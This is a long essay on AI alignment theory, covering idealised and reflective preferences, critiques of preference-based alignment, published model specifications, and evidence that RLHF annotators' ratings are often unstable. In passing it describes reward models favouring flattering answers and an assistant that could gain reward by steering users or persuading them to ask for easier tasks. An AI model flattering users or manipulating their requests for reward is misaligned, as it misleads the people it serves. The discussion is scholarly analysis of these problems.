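Even if an ideal adviser were possible, the actual person might have no reason to follow its advice. Shemmer describes an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving difficult theorems. That self's desire to work on another theorem has little to do with what would be good for the labourer. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* similarly contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in an abstract puzzle about patterns on a grid.

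Railton's second step is meant to solve this by having A+ give advice for A's situation rather than their own. But Shemmer asks what standard A+ should use. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that shows John's goals, not what is good for the neighbour. If A+ wanted a life of leisure for themselves and a life of hard work for A, we would suspect A+ of malice. We could require A+ to be benevolent, but that means wanting what is good for A, which the theory was supposed to explain. *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) poses a related dilemma in which Railton's account either lacks normative force or is circular.

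Imagining being in A's position can also distort A+'s advice. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes a case in which A's strongest desire is to die if A ever becomes less intelligent. A+ shares this desire but is far more intelligent than A. If A+ imagines dropping to A's level, A+ will want to die, although A hasn't declined. One repair is to keep the desire tied to A's own level of intelligence, so that A+ wants only that A never falls below it.

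A more general reply is to limit how far the adviser may depart from the actual person. Rosati suggested that an informed standpoint can keep its authority as long as it addresses the concerns that made the person look for a better view. Shemmer adds that the adviser must be able, at least in principle, to justify the advice to someone the person has good reason to trust. Yudkowsky's rule for ordinary human helpers is stricter. They shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and they should defer if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees.

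These limits lead to a modest idealisation, which corrects only what the person would recognise as an error. The assistant could decline to give a fifth reassurance on the grounds that the user would accept that the first four didn't help, but not on the grounds that a wiser version of the user would have taken up meditation. This idealisation also covers the tenant who doesn't know that the landlord has to repair the damp, since one sentence about the law would probably be enough to show the tenant the mistake. It does less for people whose expectations have adapted to long deprivation, because they may need to see a different way of living before they recognise what they lack.

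### The order of reflection

The order and form in which people learn facts can affect what they end up wanting. David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that the same facts can be represented in many ways, and that different representations can move a person differently. A risk may seem small when given as a percentage but frightening when shown in a photograph, and Brandt's requirement that facts be represented vividly doesn't determine which to use. Information can also change desires without giving any reason for the change. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* includes the example of someone who learns everything about snails and, through a quirk of psychology, develops a deep desire to count blades of grass. It would be odd to conclude that counting grass had been good for them all along.

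Shemmer considers a fully informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that the evidence allowed but didn't require, so the same person might have taken in the same evidence and never converted. Yudkowsky accepts that reflection can branch like this. He accepts that several possible future Freds, each with years of education, might build different AIs, and that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different stable results. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "normative ambiguity" for the related case in which no single policy is best by the standards of every self a person could become.

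An assistant can choose to act only on conclusions the user would reach in any reasonable order of reflection. The anxious user would presumably want to know that the calm is lasting for less time, whatever they learned first. Whether they would rather become self-reliant or happily lean on friends may depend on whose stories they hear first, so the assistant should leave that open. Yudkowsky likewise wanted the AI to keep options open where humanity's future choices are unpredictable.

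Someone still has to decide which orders are reasonable. A cult recruiter's carefully arranged sequence of true facts shouldn't count, but a developer shouldn't exclude a sequence just because of the conclusion people reach from it.

### The rational agent inside the person

Economists call their form of idealisation preference purification. When people's choices are inconsistent, the economist tries to reconstruct what they would have chosen without errors of reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that removing the errors may not leave a definite preference.

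In one experiment, students put a money value on a coffee mug. The median was $7.12 among those who had been given the mug and could sell it back, and $3.12 among those who could choose either the mug or money. Both groups could leave with either the mug or money. Owning the mug for a few minutes is hardly a good reason to value it at more than twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

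Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with perfect attention, knowledge, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly how good the cake tastes and how much healthier the fruit is, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by choosing whichever is more prominent, as Joe does. He could adopt a fixed preference to be consistent, but he would be inventing it rather than uncovering one Joe already had. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an inner rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell, and that psychology gives us no reason to expect such preferences.

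Daniel Hausman replied that purifying preferences doesn't require a theory about a rational agent hidden inside the person. Suppose someone cares about their health, knows that sugar binges damage it, and regrets every binge. These attitudes are enough for us to say that they would choose fruit over cake if they were rational. On this view, purified preferences are the ones that would make a person's attitudes fit together.

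Hausman's reply works for the binge example because the person's knowledge, regret and long-term concerns all support the same correction. It doesn't work for the mug example, since a student could become consistent by settling on $3, $7 or anything in between. The two sides are closer than they first appear. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden accept that people who pick a needlessly expensive tariff for identical energy are making a mistake. In their answer to Hausman, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), they also acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

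The anxious user's wish to ask less often resembles the sugar case if the user regrets asking and knows that it doesn't help. The user's preference between a gentle and a blunt answer may be more like the mug case, and depend on which one the assistant offers first.

### Undefined preferences and wrong guesses

A developer who wants to serve reflective preferences can therefore fail in two ways. There may be no fact about what the person would want, as with the mug, so collecting more data won't reveal one. Or there may be a fact that the developer gets wrong. Harsanyi conceded that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly, so any claim about them is an inference.

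Economists have tried to infer precisely what people would want on reflection. Infante and colleagues describe a method for a doctor treating an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments. The doctor fits a model to the patient's answers that includes common biases, such as giving too much weight to losses, and then recalculates the choice with the biases removed.

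A developer could treat ratings similarly. In the earlier example, 75 of 100 judges preferred the flattering answer about going freelance, which gave it a lead of 1.10 in the reward model. If the developer estimates that flattery alone adds 1.5 to a score, the corrected lead is −0.40, and the candid answer would win about 60% of the votes. If the estimate is 1.0, the corrected lead is 0.10, and the flattering answer still wins with about 52%. So the supposed reflective preference depends on an estimate the developer could easily get wrong. It also depends on treating all of the flattery as an error, but some users might take in bad news better from someone who first praises their courage, and might endorse the praise on reflection.

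The danger increases if the developer then describes the result as what users truly want. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers who claim to speak for people's "real" selves can ignore or coerce their actual selves in the name of freedom. Users would find it hard to object, because the developer could treat any objection as a sign that they hadn't reflected enough. Yudkowsky wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following someone's volition while that person protested. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he writes that some of his most painful memories are of people acting on his behalf because they thought they knew better.

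Modest idealisation offers some protection because the developer can treat each correction as a prediction and check it. If the developer predicts that the user would stop asking for reassurance after learning that it doesn't last, the assistant can tell the user that it doesn't last and see how they respond. One reply won't settle the matter, since the user may be anxious or only agreeing politely. But if the user understands the point, considers it calmly and still wants reassurance, the developer should stop claiming that the user really wants to be refused.

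Yudkowsky doesn't extend the rule for friends to very powerful AI systems. If a genie warned Fred that his wish would kill him and then granted it anyway, Yudkowsky would consider that little better than shooting Fred. An assistant should also refuse some requests that users stand by after hearing every warning. But it can refuse because the request is dangerous, without claiming to know what the user would want on reflection.

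## The case for role norms and values over preferences

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a job reference in the name of a manager who never existed. The user knows the risk of getting caught, has thought about it carefully and still wants the letter. Nothing in the user's preferences, stated or reflective, gives the assistant a reason to refuse. The employer would presumably prefer not to be deceived, but most people would say the assistant should refuse because a decent assistant doesn't forge references, not because the employer's preference is stronger than the user's.

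That judgment, like the third position, is based on the assistant's role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend the third position by attacking four assumptions they call preferentist. The first is that people act roughly as if maximising a utility function that represents their preferences. The second is that rational agents maximise expected utility, so developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard. The third is that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as it can, and the fourth is that a system serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate. These assumptions are a cluster of views rather than a single theory, and most alignment methods rely on at least two of them.

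### Values without a common scale

A utility function puts everything a person cares about on one scale. Some values don't seem to fit on one scale, and philosophers call them incommensurable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can either stay in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. Even after long thought, this person may not prefer either option.

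This person can be torn between staying and moving without finding them equally good, so the two options shouldn't automatically get the same score. Suppose the second country offers a $500 moving grant. If the options had been exactly equal, the grant would make moving the better one, but the person is probably as torn as before. If each option gets a single score, moving with the grant must score higher than moving without it, so staying can't tie with both.

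Two scores can represent the choice. Suppose the person rates staying at 9 for freedom and 2 for security, moving at 1 and 8, and moving with the grant at 1 and 8.1. One option counts as better only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one. The grant then improves the move, but staying still can't be ranked against either version of the move. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend this kind of representation and cite studies from 2019 and 2023 that found such gaps in people's preferences.

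A reward model trained on comparisons can't distinguish annotators who are torn between two answers from annotators who are indifferent. If annotators have to pick one answer and half choose each of two countries, the Bradley-Terry formula gives both recommendations the same score. A slightly warmer tone could then decide which country the assistant recommends, even though the annotators were torn.

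A preference also leaves out the person's reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call it a thin concept because it only ranks one option above another. Thick concepts, such as honesty, health and humour, both describe something and evaluate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several thick concepts, weighs these evaluations against each other as far as possible, and acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete.

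The user who wants to go freelance might compare the two careers on income, independence and health, and decide that independence matters most. A month later, a client offers a well-paid contract with fixed office hours. An assistant that knows only that the user chose freelancing can't tell whether the contract suits them, but one that knows the reason can at least point out that fixed hours would limit their independence. This is why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard preferences as proxies. People construct preferences from values, norms and reasons, so an assistant that learns only the preferences is likely to go wrong when circumstances change.

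A defender of utility functions could treat independence and income as features and give each a weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this approach captures part of the truth, but it assumes that people can always trade one value against another. It also makes values look easier to measure than they are. To judge whether an answer was helpful, for example, someone has to work out what the user was trying to do and whether the answer brought them closer to doing it.

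### Rationality with gaps

The usual argument for a complete ranking is that anyone without one can be led into a loss. Suppose the person in the migration example has an offer to move with the $500 grant. They don't prefer it to staying, so they agree to swap it for staying. They don't prefer staying to moving without the grant either, so they swap again and have given up $500 for nothing.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on a 2023 reply by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The person can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. If they had given up the move with the grant, they would refuse the move without it. They can follow this rule and still have no preference between the two countries, so the argument doesn't show that a rational agent needs a complete ranking.

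An AI assistant with a complete ranking of careers or countries might steer a user who has no preference yet towards the option it ranks highest. If its reward adds up over many tasks, it could also get more reward by persuading users to ask for things that are easier to deliver. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an assistant could instead have a complete ranking within each task and none across tasks, though they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

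Expected utility theory also provides no way of criticising a person's basic aims. It gives grounds for telling the user with the invented manager that a cheaper forgery would work as well, but not that deceiving an employer is wrong, unless the user already cares about that.

### Serving one person, then many

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that matching preferences works for narrow tasks. Someone booking a trip can usually say how much extra they would pay to save an hour. An assistant that helps a person for years has a harder job because the person's preferences may change without becoming better informed. The assistant then has to choose between the person's earlier and later preferences. It could average them, but the preferences don't determine how much weight each should get.

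When many people give feedback, developers also have to combine their judgments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2024 result showing that RLHF on pooled comparisons is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. Suppose 100 annotators compare three answers to the question about freelancing. Sixty rank the flattering answer first, the candid one second and a vague one last. The other forty rank the candid answer first, the vague one second and the flattering one last. With two points for first place and one for second, the candid answer wins by 140 points to 120. If the developer drops the vague answer, which nobody ranked first, the flattering answer wins by sixty votes to forty. The annotators' combined preference therefore depends partly on which answers the developer chose to show them.

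Even perfectly counted preferences can be the wrong basis for training an AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, which may accurately reflect their enjoyment, but the answers leave out the writers' claim to their work. Similarly, if most annotators don't notice a form of discrimination, a model trained on their majority verdicts about harm won't learn to avoid it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would consider giving copyright holders a veto. They would also consider giving more weight to the people most affected by a harm, partly because these people often know more about it.

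They also reject the idea of one powerful system that works out what all of humanity prefers and maximises it. They argue that the calculation would be intractable, that no developer would have an incentive to make such a system impartial, and that the attempt would concentrate enormous power. They would rather have many AI systems, each following norms suited to its particular use.

### The good assistant

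Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose holding a general-purpose assistant to the standard of a good assistant. A good assistant admits that it may not know what a person values and doesn't assume that a preference from one part of life applies in another. When a choice is hard because the options are incomparable, it helps the person understand them and doesn't pretend that one is best. If a request conflicts with the values behind it, the assistant gives priority to the values, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it may try to dissuade someone who wants to hurt another person in anger, and it may refuse to help with direct harm.

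By this standard, the assistant should ask the would-be freelancer about savings because competent advisers do. It doesn't need to predict that the user will eventually be grateful. If the user still decides to resign after the warning, the assistant should write a good resignation letter, since respecting such decisions is part of the same role. It should decline to forge the reference. In the migration example, it should explain what life is like in each country and leave the choice open.

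The assistant still has to learn what each user prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish this from learning how to help someone given their preferences, which the standard governs. They think developers already use such standards to some extent. In many RLHF projects, annotators judge which answer is more truthful or follows the instructions better, rather than which one they would like to receive. Researchers call these judgments preferences, but the annotators are assessing whether an answer meets a standard.

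### Norms that people with different values could accept

People disagree about what makes an assistant good, and existing customs aren't a safe guide, since many social norms are oppressive. Addressing this disagreement in 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel favoured an AI that, in a phrase Zhi-Xuan and colleagues quote, "does what it morally ought to do", as an individual or society defines it. He thought developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, and that they didn't have to discover the true moral theory first. One way is to look for principles that people already support for different reasons, as a Christian and an atheist might both support a rule against torture. Another is to ask which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society.

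Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a general moral standard too abstract to apply, so they limit the agreement to particular roles. People who cannot agree on how to live might still agree on what a tutor or a medical assistant should do. They also draw on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, under which a principle is acceptable only if no one could reasonably reject it.

A contractualist test can give a different result from adding up preferences. Suppose a rule lets assistants flatter users. 99 people gain one unit of enjoyment each, and one person loses 50 units because flattery encourages them to quit their job, with ruinous results. The total is 99 − 50 = 49, so the rule passes if we add up preferences. In a simple version of the contractualist test, we compare individual complaints. The rule fails because the person who loses 50 has a much stronger complaint against flattery than any of the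 99 has against candour.

The same feature can make contractualism too strict. Almost any useful rule will burden somebody heavily, and comparing complaints one by one leaves out how many people benefit. A rule against flattery is an easy case because the 99 lose little and can still ask for encouragement. A rule about how readily an assistant should discuss drug doses is much harder, since both candour and caution could harm some people's health.

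### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Instructions are usually the clearest signal of what people value, but a model should also consider other evidence.

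Supporters of reflective preferences treat an instruction partly as evidence of what the user would want on reflection. OpenAI is wary of taking this idea too far. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the company criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Its example is an angry email that the user might later regret. The model can mention the likely regret and help the user think again, but it shouldn't act as if the user had already decided against sending it. Mowshowitz describes the policy, roughly, as warning people that they are being foolish and then letting them be foolish. A predicted reflective preference therefore gives the model a reason to speak up, but the model should still follow the user's stated preference about the email.

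The guidance on sycophancy relies more on the norms of a role. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model should approach questions objectively unless users explicitly ask for a particular perspective, and that it shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks they would like to hear. The model can, however, adapt its style to what people seem to like. If the would-be freelancer has always given a thumbs-up to praise, the assistant may use a warmer tone, but it shouldn't make the user's finances sound safer than they are.

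OpenAI's value of care includes following relevant social and professional norms, which is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. OpenAI's value of human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This fits the argument from respect but goes further than leaving people alone. For example, a tenant who doesn't know about the legal right to repairs can choose freely among tips for living with damp, but would have more real choice after learning about it.

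### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a long description of the values and character that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic uses this description in training, and it explains the reasons for its guidance instead of only listing rules. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI writes principles and rules of action.

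The constitution directs Claude to care about users' well-being, which includes their interests as well as their preferences. It also distinguishes kinds of reliance by whether the person would endorse them on reflection. Someone who has Claude write a spreadsheet formula every week may be happy never to learn how to write one. An anxious user who asks for reassurance forty times might be horrified by the habit. Both rely heavily on Claude, but by this test only the second user's reliance is a problem.

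This is a reflective-preference test, though the document is about character. Other parts of the document apply regardless of what the user would endorse. If aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety and ethics ahead of being helpful, so a user's considered wish for a forged reference wouldn't be enough to justify writing one. Both companies combine the three positions, using stated preferences to settle most decisions about a user's own affairs, reflective preferences to decide when to raise a concern, and norms to set the limits.

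### Preferences by the back door

Developers have to learn norms from somebody's judgments, so a critic could say that they are only relabeling preference data as data about norms. Suppose a developer asks 100 annotators which answer a good adviser would give to the would-be freelancer, and 75 choose the flattering one. The reward model will favor that answer by the same margin as if those 75 had been choosing the answer they preferred.

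The wording of the question changes what counts as a mistake. A majority of 75 votes out of 100 is hard to dispute if the aim is to satisfy the annotators. But if the aim is good advice, all 75 may be wrong, and someone could show this by pointing out that they didn't know how long freelancers wait for their first payment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preferences as data from which a model learns an approximation of the standard, and deny only that satisfying those preferences is the aim.

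Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, go further and recommend aligning AI with principles that people state in advance rather than with observed behaviour. They argue that people are fairly good at stating rational principles but rather bad at acting on them. They accept that a principle can use observations. For example, a developer could adopt the rule "follow the annotators' majority unless the answer leaves out a serious financial risk". The votes would still matter, but people could examine and debate the rule that limits them.

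Neither reply removes bias from the judgments. An annotator who enjoys warmth may sincerely believe that the warmer answer is better advice. Rodemann and colleagues list several errors of this kind from survey research, such as a tendency to agree or to choose the first option, and note that these errors don't shrink as the sample grows. Asking about a role helps only if annotators can distinguish what they like from what the role requires. Written principles help only if people judge better when writing them than when comparing answers.

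If a norm is right because people would accept it on reflection, it seems to rest on their reflective preferences after all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come close to conceding this when they discuss the veto for copyright holders. They say the veto could rest on mutual respect or be a policy that everyone would prefer once they understood its benefits and drawbacks.

A supporter of reflective preferences could therefore accept much of the case for norms. The two positions would still differ in practice, because the general rule a user prefers may conflict with what they want in their own case. A user might support a rule against forged references for everyone and still, after careful thought, want an exception for themselves. An assistant that follows the norm would refuse to write the letter, while one that serves only that user's reflective preference would write it.

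### Who writes the norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate and agree on its norms. Neither company's document came from a negotiation like that. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can comment or propose changes, dozens have written parts of the text, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final version. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, which may often coincide with what is good for users but is a different aim.

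OpenAI answers this partly by limiting its own influence. It says it doesn't want to decide what is moral for everyone, so it keeps the fixed rules few and mostly prohibitive, and lets users and developers change the defaults. If someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without demanding an ethical justification. This leaves users a lot of freedom, but it is also a moral position that a public health researcher could reasonably reject.

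Publishing the norms is a better answer, because a developer has to make value judgments under any method. Han and colleagues had to decide how much helpfulness and safety should count, and someone has to write the guidelines and recruit the annotators for every annotation project. Users can read a written norm and object to it, which they can't do with judgments built into a reward model. OpenAI reports that public feedback led to many changes in earlier versions of its rulebook. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the company asked people where they disagree with the balance struck in the October version.

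Inviting comments still falls well short of agreement, since the company decides which ones to act on. A published norm also doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. In OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance, and the company acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the October version. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. In those cases, the rest of the training determines what a norm such as candour means in practice, and that training may include the same ratings that rewarded flattery.

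## Whether feedback expresses a settled preference

All three positions assume that feedback carries information about the person who gives it. Developers can satisfy stated preferences only if a thumbs-up expresses one, and they can correct preferences only if users have them. Developers who train on norms need annotators whose views of good advice stay much the same from day to day. But since the 1960s, survey researchers and psychologists have found that people often answer questions without having a settled view.

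### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position* that the answers on several issues correlated only weakly, as if many respondents had picked at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the results change greatly when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. Annotators who have no preference can't report that if the annotation screen doesn't allow a tie.

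In other cases people do form a preference, but only while answering. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used bets to show in 1971 that the preference can then depend on how the question is asked. Suppose a safe bet has an 80% chance of paying $10 and a long shot has a 10% chance of paying $80, so each is worth $8 on average. Someone might choose the safe bet over the long shot, yet price the safe bet at $7 and the long shot at $10. If they traded at those prices, a dealer could buy their safe bet for $7, sell them the long shot for $10, and then let them swap it for the safe bet they prefer, leaving them with their original bet and $3 less.

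The usual explanation for these preference reversals is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. AI developers also use both methods, since a comparison is a choice and a score is more like a price. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four models at once, then scored each conversation from 0 to 100 and ranked the models. The scores and the ranking gave the same favourite in 68.8% of trials, far above the 25% expected by chance. In the remaining trials, nearly a third, the winner depended on which method the developer used, though many of these mismatches may have been near-ties rather than true reversals.

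People's stated preferences also depend on wording. Barbara McNeil, Amos Tversky and colleagues found in 1982 that people choose differently when they read that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they read that it has a 10% mortality rate, though the two mean the same thing. An assistant might likewise get a better rating for telling the would-be freelancer that seven in ten freelancers last a year than for saying that three in ten give up within a year.

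### Four kinds of annotation

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to RLHF data and sort annotators' responses into four kinds. A non-attitude is a response with no preference behind it. A constructed preference forms during the task, from whatever the annotator notices. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or a misunderstanding of it. A genuine preference reflects the annotator's own values or tastes, though it may not be fully formed.

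They propose using consistency to tell these apart, because a settled preference should stay the same under changes that don't matter. A developer can ask the same question at another time, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or ask different questions about the same value. Someone without a view is likely to answer differently when asked again, and someone who builds a preference on the spot is likely to be swayed by the rewording.

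These tests don't detect when one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" and another always takes it to mean "informative", because each annotator is consistent. The two are answering different questions, but their disagreement looks like a clash of values, which would be a problem of aggregation.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied repeated questions using PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected from 1,500 people in late 2023 and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants talked to 21 models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points. The researchers sorted the cases by hand.

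| Kind of response | Example of one person's scores | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
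| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing with a political claim: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

The counts are weak evidence of how common each kind of case is, because the analysis began with inconsistent cases. The sorting also relied on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, a result that this rule nearly guarantees. The overall rate of inconsistency is also uncertain. In the main analysis, 20% of 683 pairs of similar items had scores at least 15 points apart, but in an appendix that used a much larger pool of pairs, the figure was about 55%.

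The researchers tested the effect of wording using PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. An annotator's two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71% of 281 cases, and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, the researchers judged one request to be worse, such as a more graphic story about children hurting a cat. In 8% of 392 cases, the annotator rated the milder request as more harmful by over 15 points.

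### What filtering annotators changes

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out the less consistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points on the 100-point scale. Consistent annotators tended to be stricter, so the inconsistency didn't cancel out as random error would. An AI model trained on everyone's ratings would be more permissive than one trained only on the consistent annotators' ratings.

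Both figures need qualifying. The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the halves contribute equally, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall mean by half the gap, or about 6.6 points. The flips come from simulated panels of five annotators, which are small enough for a close majority to change by chance. An appendix reports 17 flipped requests for panels drawn from the consistent half and 11 for panels drawn from the other half, but doesn't show how these counts produce 18.6%.

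The measure of consistency is a bigger problem, because this part of the study doesn't use repeated answers. For each annotator and each theme, such as animal cruelty, it computes

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / expected variance of a random set of the annotator's ratings

A value near 1 means that the annotator's ratings within a theme are no more alike than ratings picked at random. Suppose one annotator scores five requests about animal cruelty at 90 each, and another scores them at 15, 35, 55, 75 and 95. If their ratings vary equally overall, the second annotator counts as less consistent, but may be distinguishing teasing from torture. The result shows that verdicts about harm depend on which annotators a developer keeps, but it doesn't show that the permissive annotators had no real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues say that whether filtering improves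 a reward model remains an open question.

### Whether inconsistency means there is no preference

Someone who scores the same greeting 10 and then 100 may have had a reason for each score. PRISM participants scored up to four models' replies to each opening prompt, so the greeting may have looked good beside some replies and poor beside others. The person who gave the neutral reply about Kanye West 87 and then 54 may value both balance and straight answers, and may have noticed a different one each time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that developers can reasonably train on it. They worry that a standard model of random variation can't distinguish this person from someone who has no view or who is reacting to the wording.

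*Moral Change or Noise?*, by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, measured how much people waver in moral choices. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts about them shuffled. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. They departed from their most common answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

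Someone who tossed a coin each time would give their less frequent answer 34% to 38% of the time over six to ten showings of the same choice, so these people as a group weren't answering at random. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured one patient, and less so when the facts were more divided. People who took longer to answer were also somewhat less consistent, which carelessness alone doesn't easily explain. However, about two thirds of those who passed the attention checks didn't complete three sessions, and those who stayed may have been unusually diligent.

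Some participants came to rely increasingly on the fact that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or may have been working out what they believed. A developer should trust their earlier answers if they were tired, but their later answers if they were working out their views. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers also need to collect people's reasons.

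The reasons people give for their choices can also be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers and explain some of their choices. On four of each person's 20 comparisons, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and described it as the one they had chosen. In 91% of these 200 cases, the person didn't report the swap. One participant had chosen an answer explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star, but then praised the swapped answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate.

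Psychologists call this choice blindness, and it makes an annotator's explanation weak evidence that the choice reflected a settled preference. Choice blindness doesn't show that the choice was arbitrary, since people chose before Wu swapped the answers. Some also gave explanations that fitted their original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, so a few may have noticed and not objected.

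### Surveys and conversations

A person's opinions of particular answers can also vary while their general aims stay the same. Before talking to any model, PRISM participants rated how important it was to them that an AI be factual, creative, safe and so on. After each conversation, they rated how much the same qualities had mattered in choosing their favourite reply. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two sets of ratings, and suggested that the particular conversations, the models or the design of the task might partly explain this.

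Part of this gap may come from how researchers measure the qualities, rather than from people not knowing what they want. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 PRISM ratings using a computer-measurable stand-in for each quality, such as the density of numbers and names for factual content. On average, people who said a quality was important to them didn't reward its stand-in any more than other people did. But they did give higher scores to models that other participants had seen as strong on that quality. The survey answers therefore contained information about what people would like that the stand-ins mostly missed.

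The survey also did not ask about length, which had a stronger association with scores than any other feature the researchers measured. A one-standard-deviation increase in length went with a score about 5.6 points higher. Someone who says they want factual answers and then rewards long ones may be contradicting themselves, or may take length as a sign of thoroughness. Participants did tend to see longer replies as more factual and informative.

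Chen and colleagues also show how a stable preference can look unstable. They split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated from each half how much the person rewarded length and 11 other features. The two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. They then ran the same procedure on simulated people whose preferences were fixed and differed by as much as the full data suggested. The correlations were still below 0.05, because about six conversations per person are too few to reveal even a stable preference.

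In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues went back to PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave. Of the 530 who returned, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People may endorse their own words too readily, since a tendency to agree is one of the survey errors Rodemann and colleagues list. But participants could also edit their statements, and while nearly half did, most of the edits were small. This suggests that a general description of what someone wants may stay useful longer than their score for any one reply.

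### Why more data can't settle everything

Collecting more answers from the same person reduces the effect of random variation. If someone gives their usual answer to a hard kidney comparison 80% of the time, and each answer is independent, the majority of three answers matches it with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. With enough repeats, a developer could learn almost exactly how often the person picks each option, but would still have to decide what those choices imply about the person's preferences.

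The usual assumption is the noisy-choice model, Boltzmann rationality, with U for an option's value to the person and β for their reliability:

P(c) ∝ exp(βU(c))

Suppose a user picks a flattering answer over a candid one 75% of the time. One explanation is that β = 1, the flattering answer has a value of 1.10, and the candid answer has a value of 0. That gap predicts the 75% split, as it did for the votes of the 100 judges.

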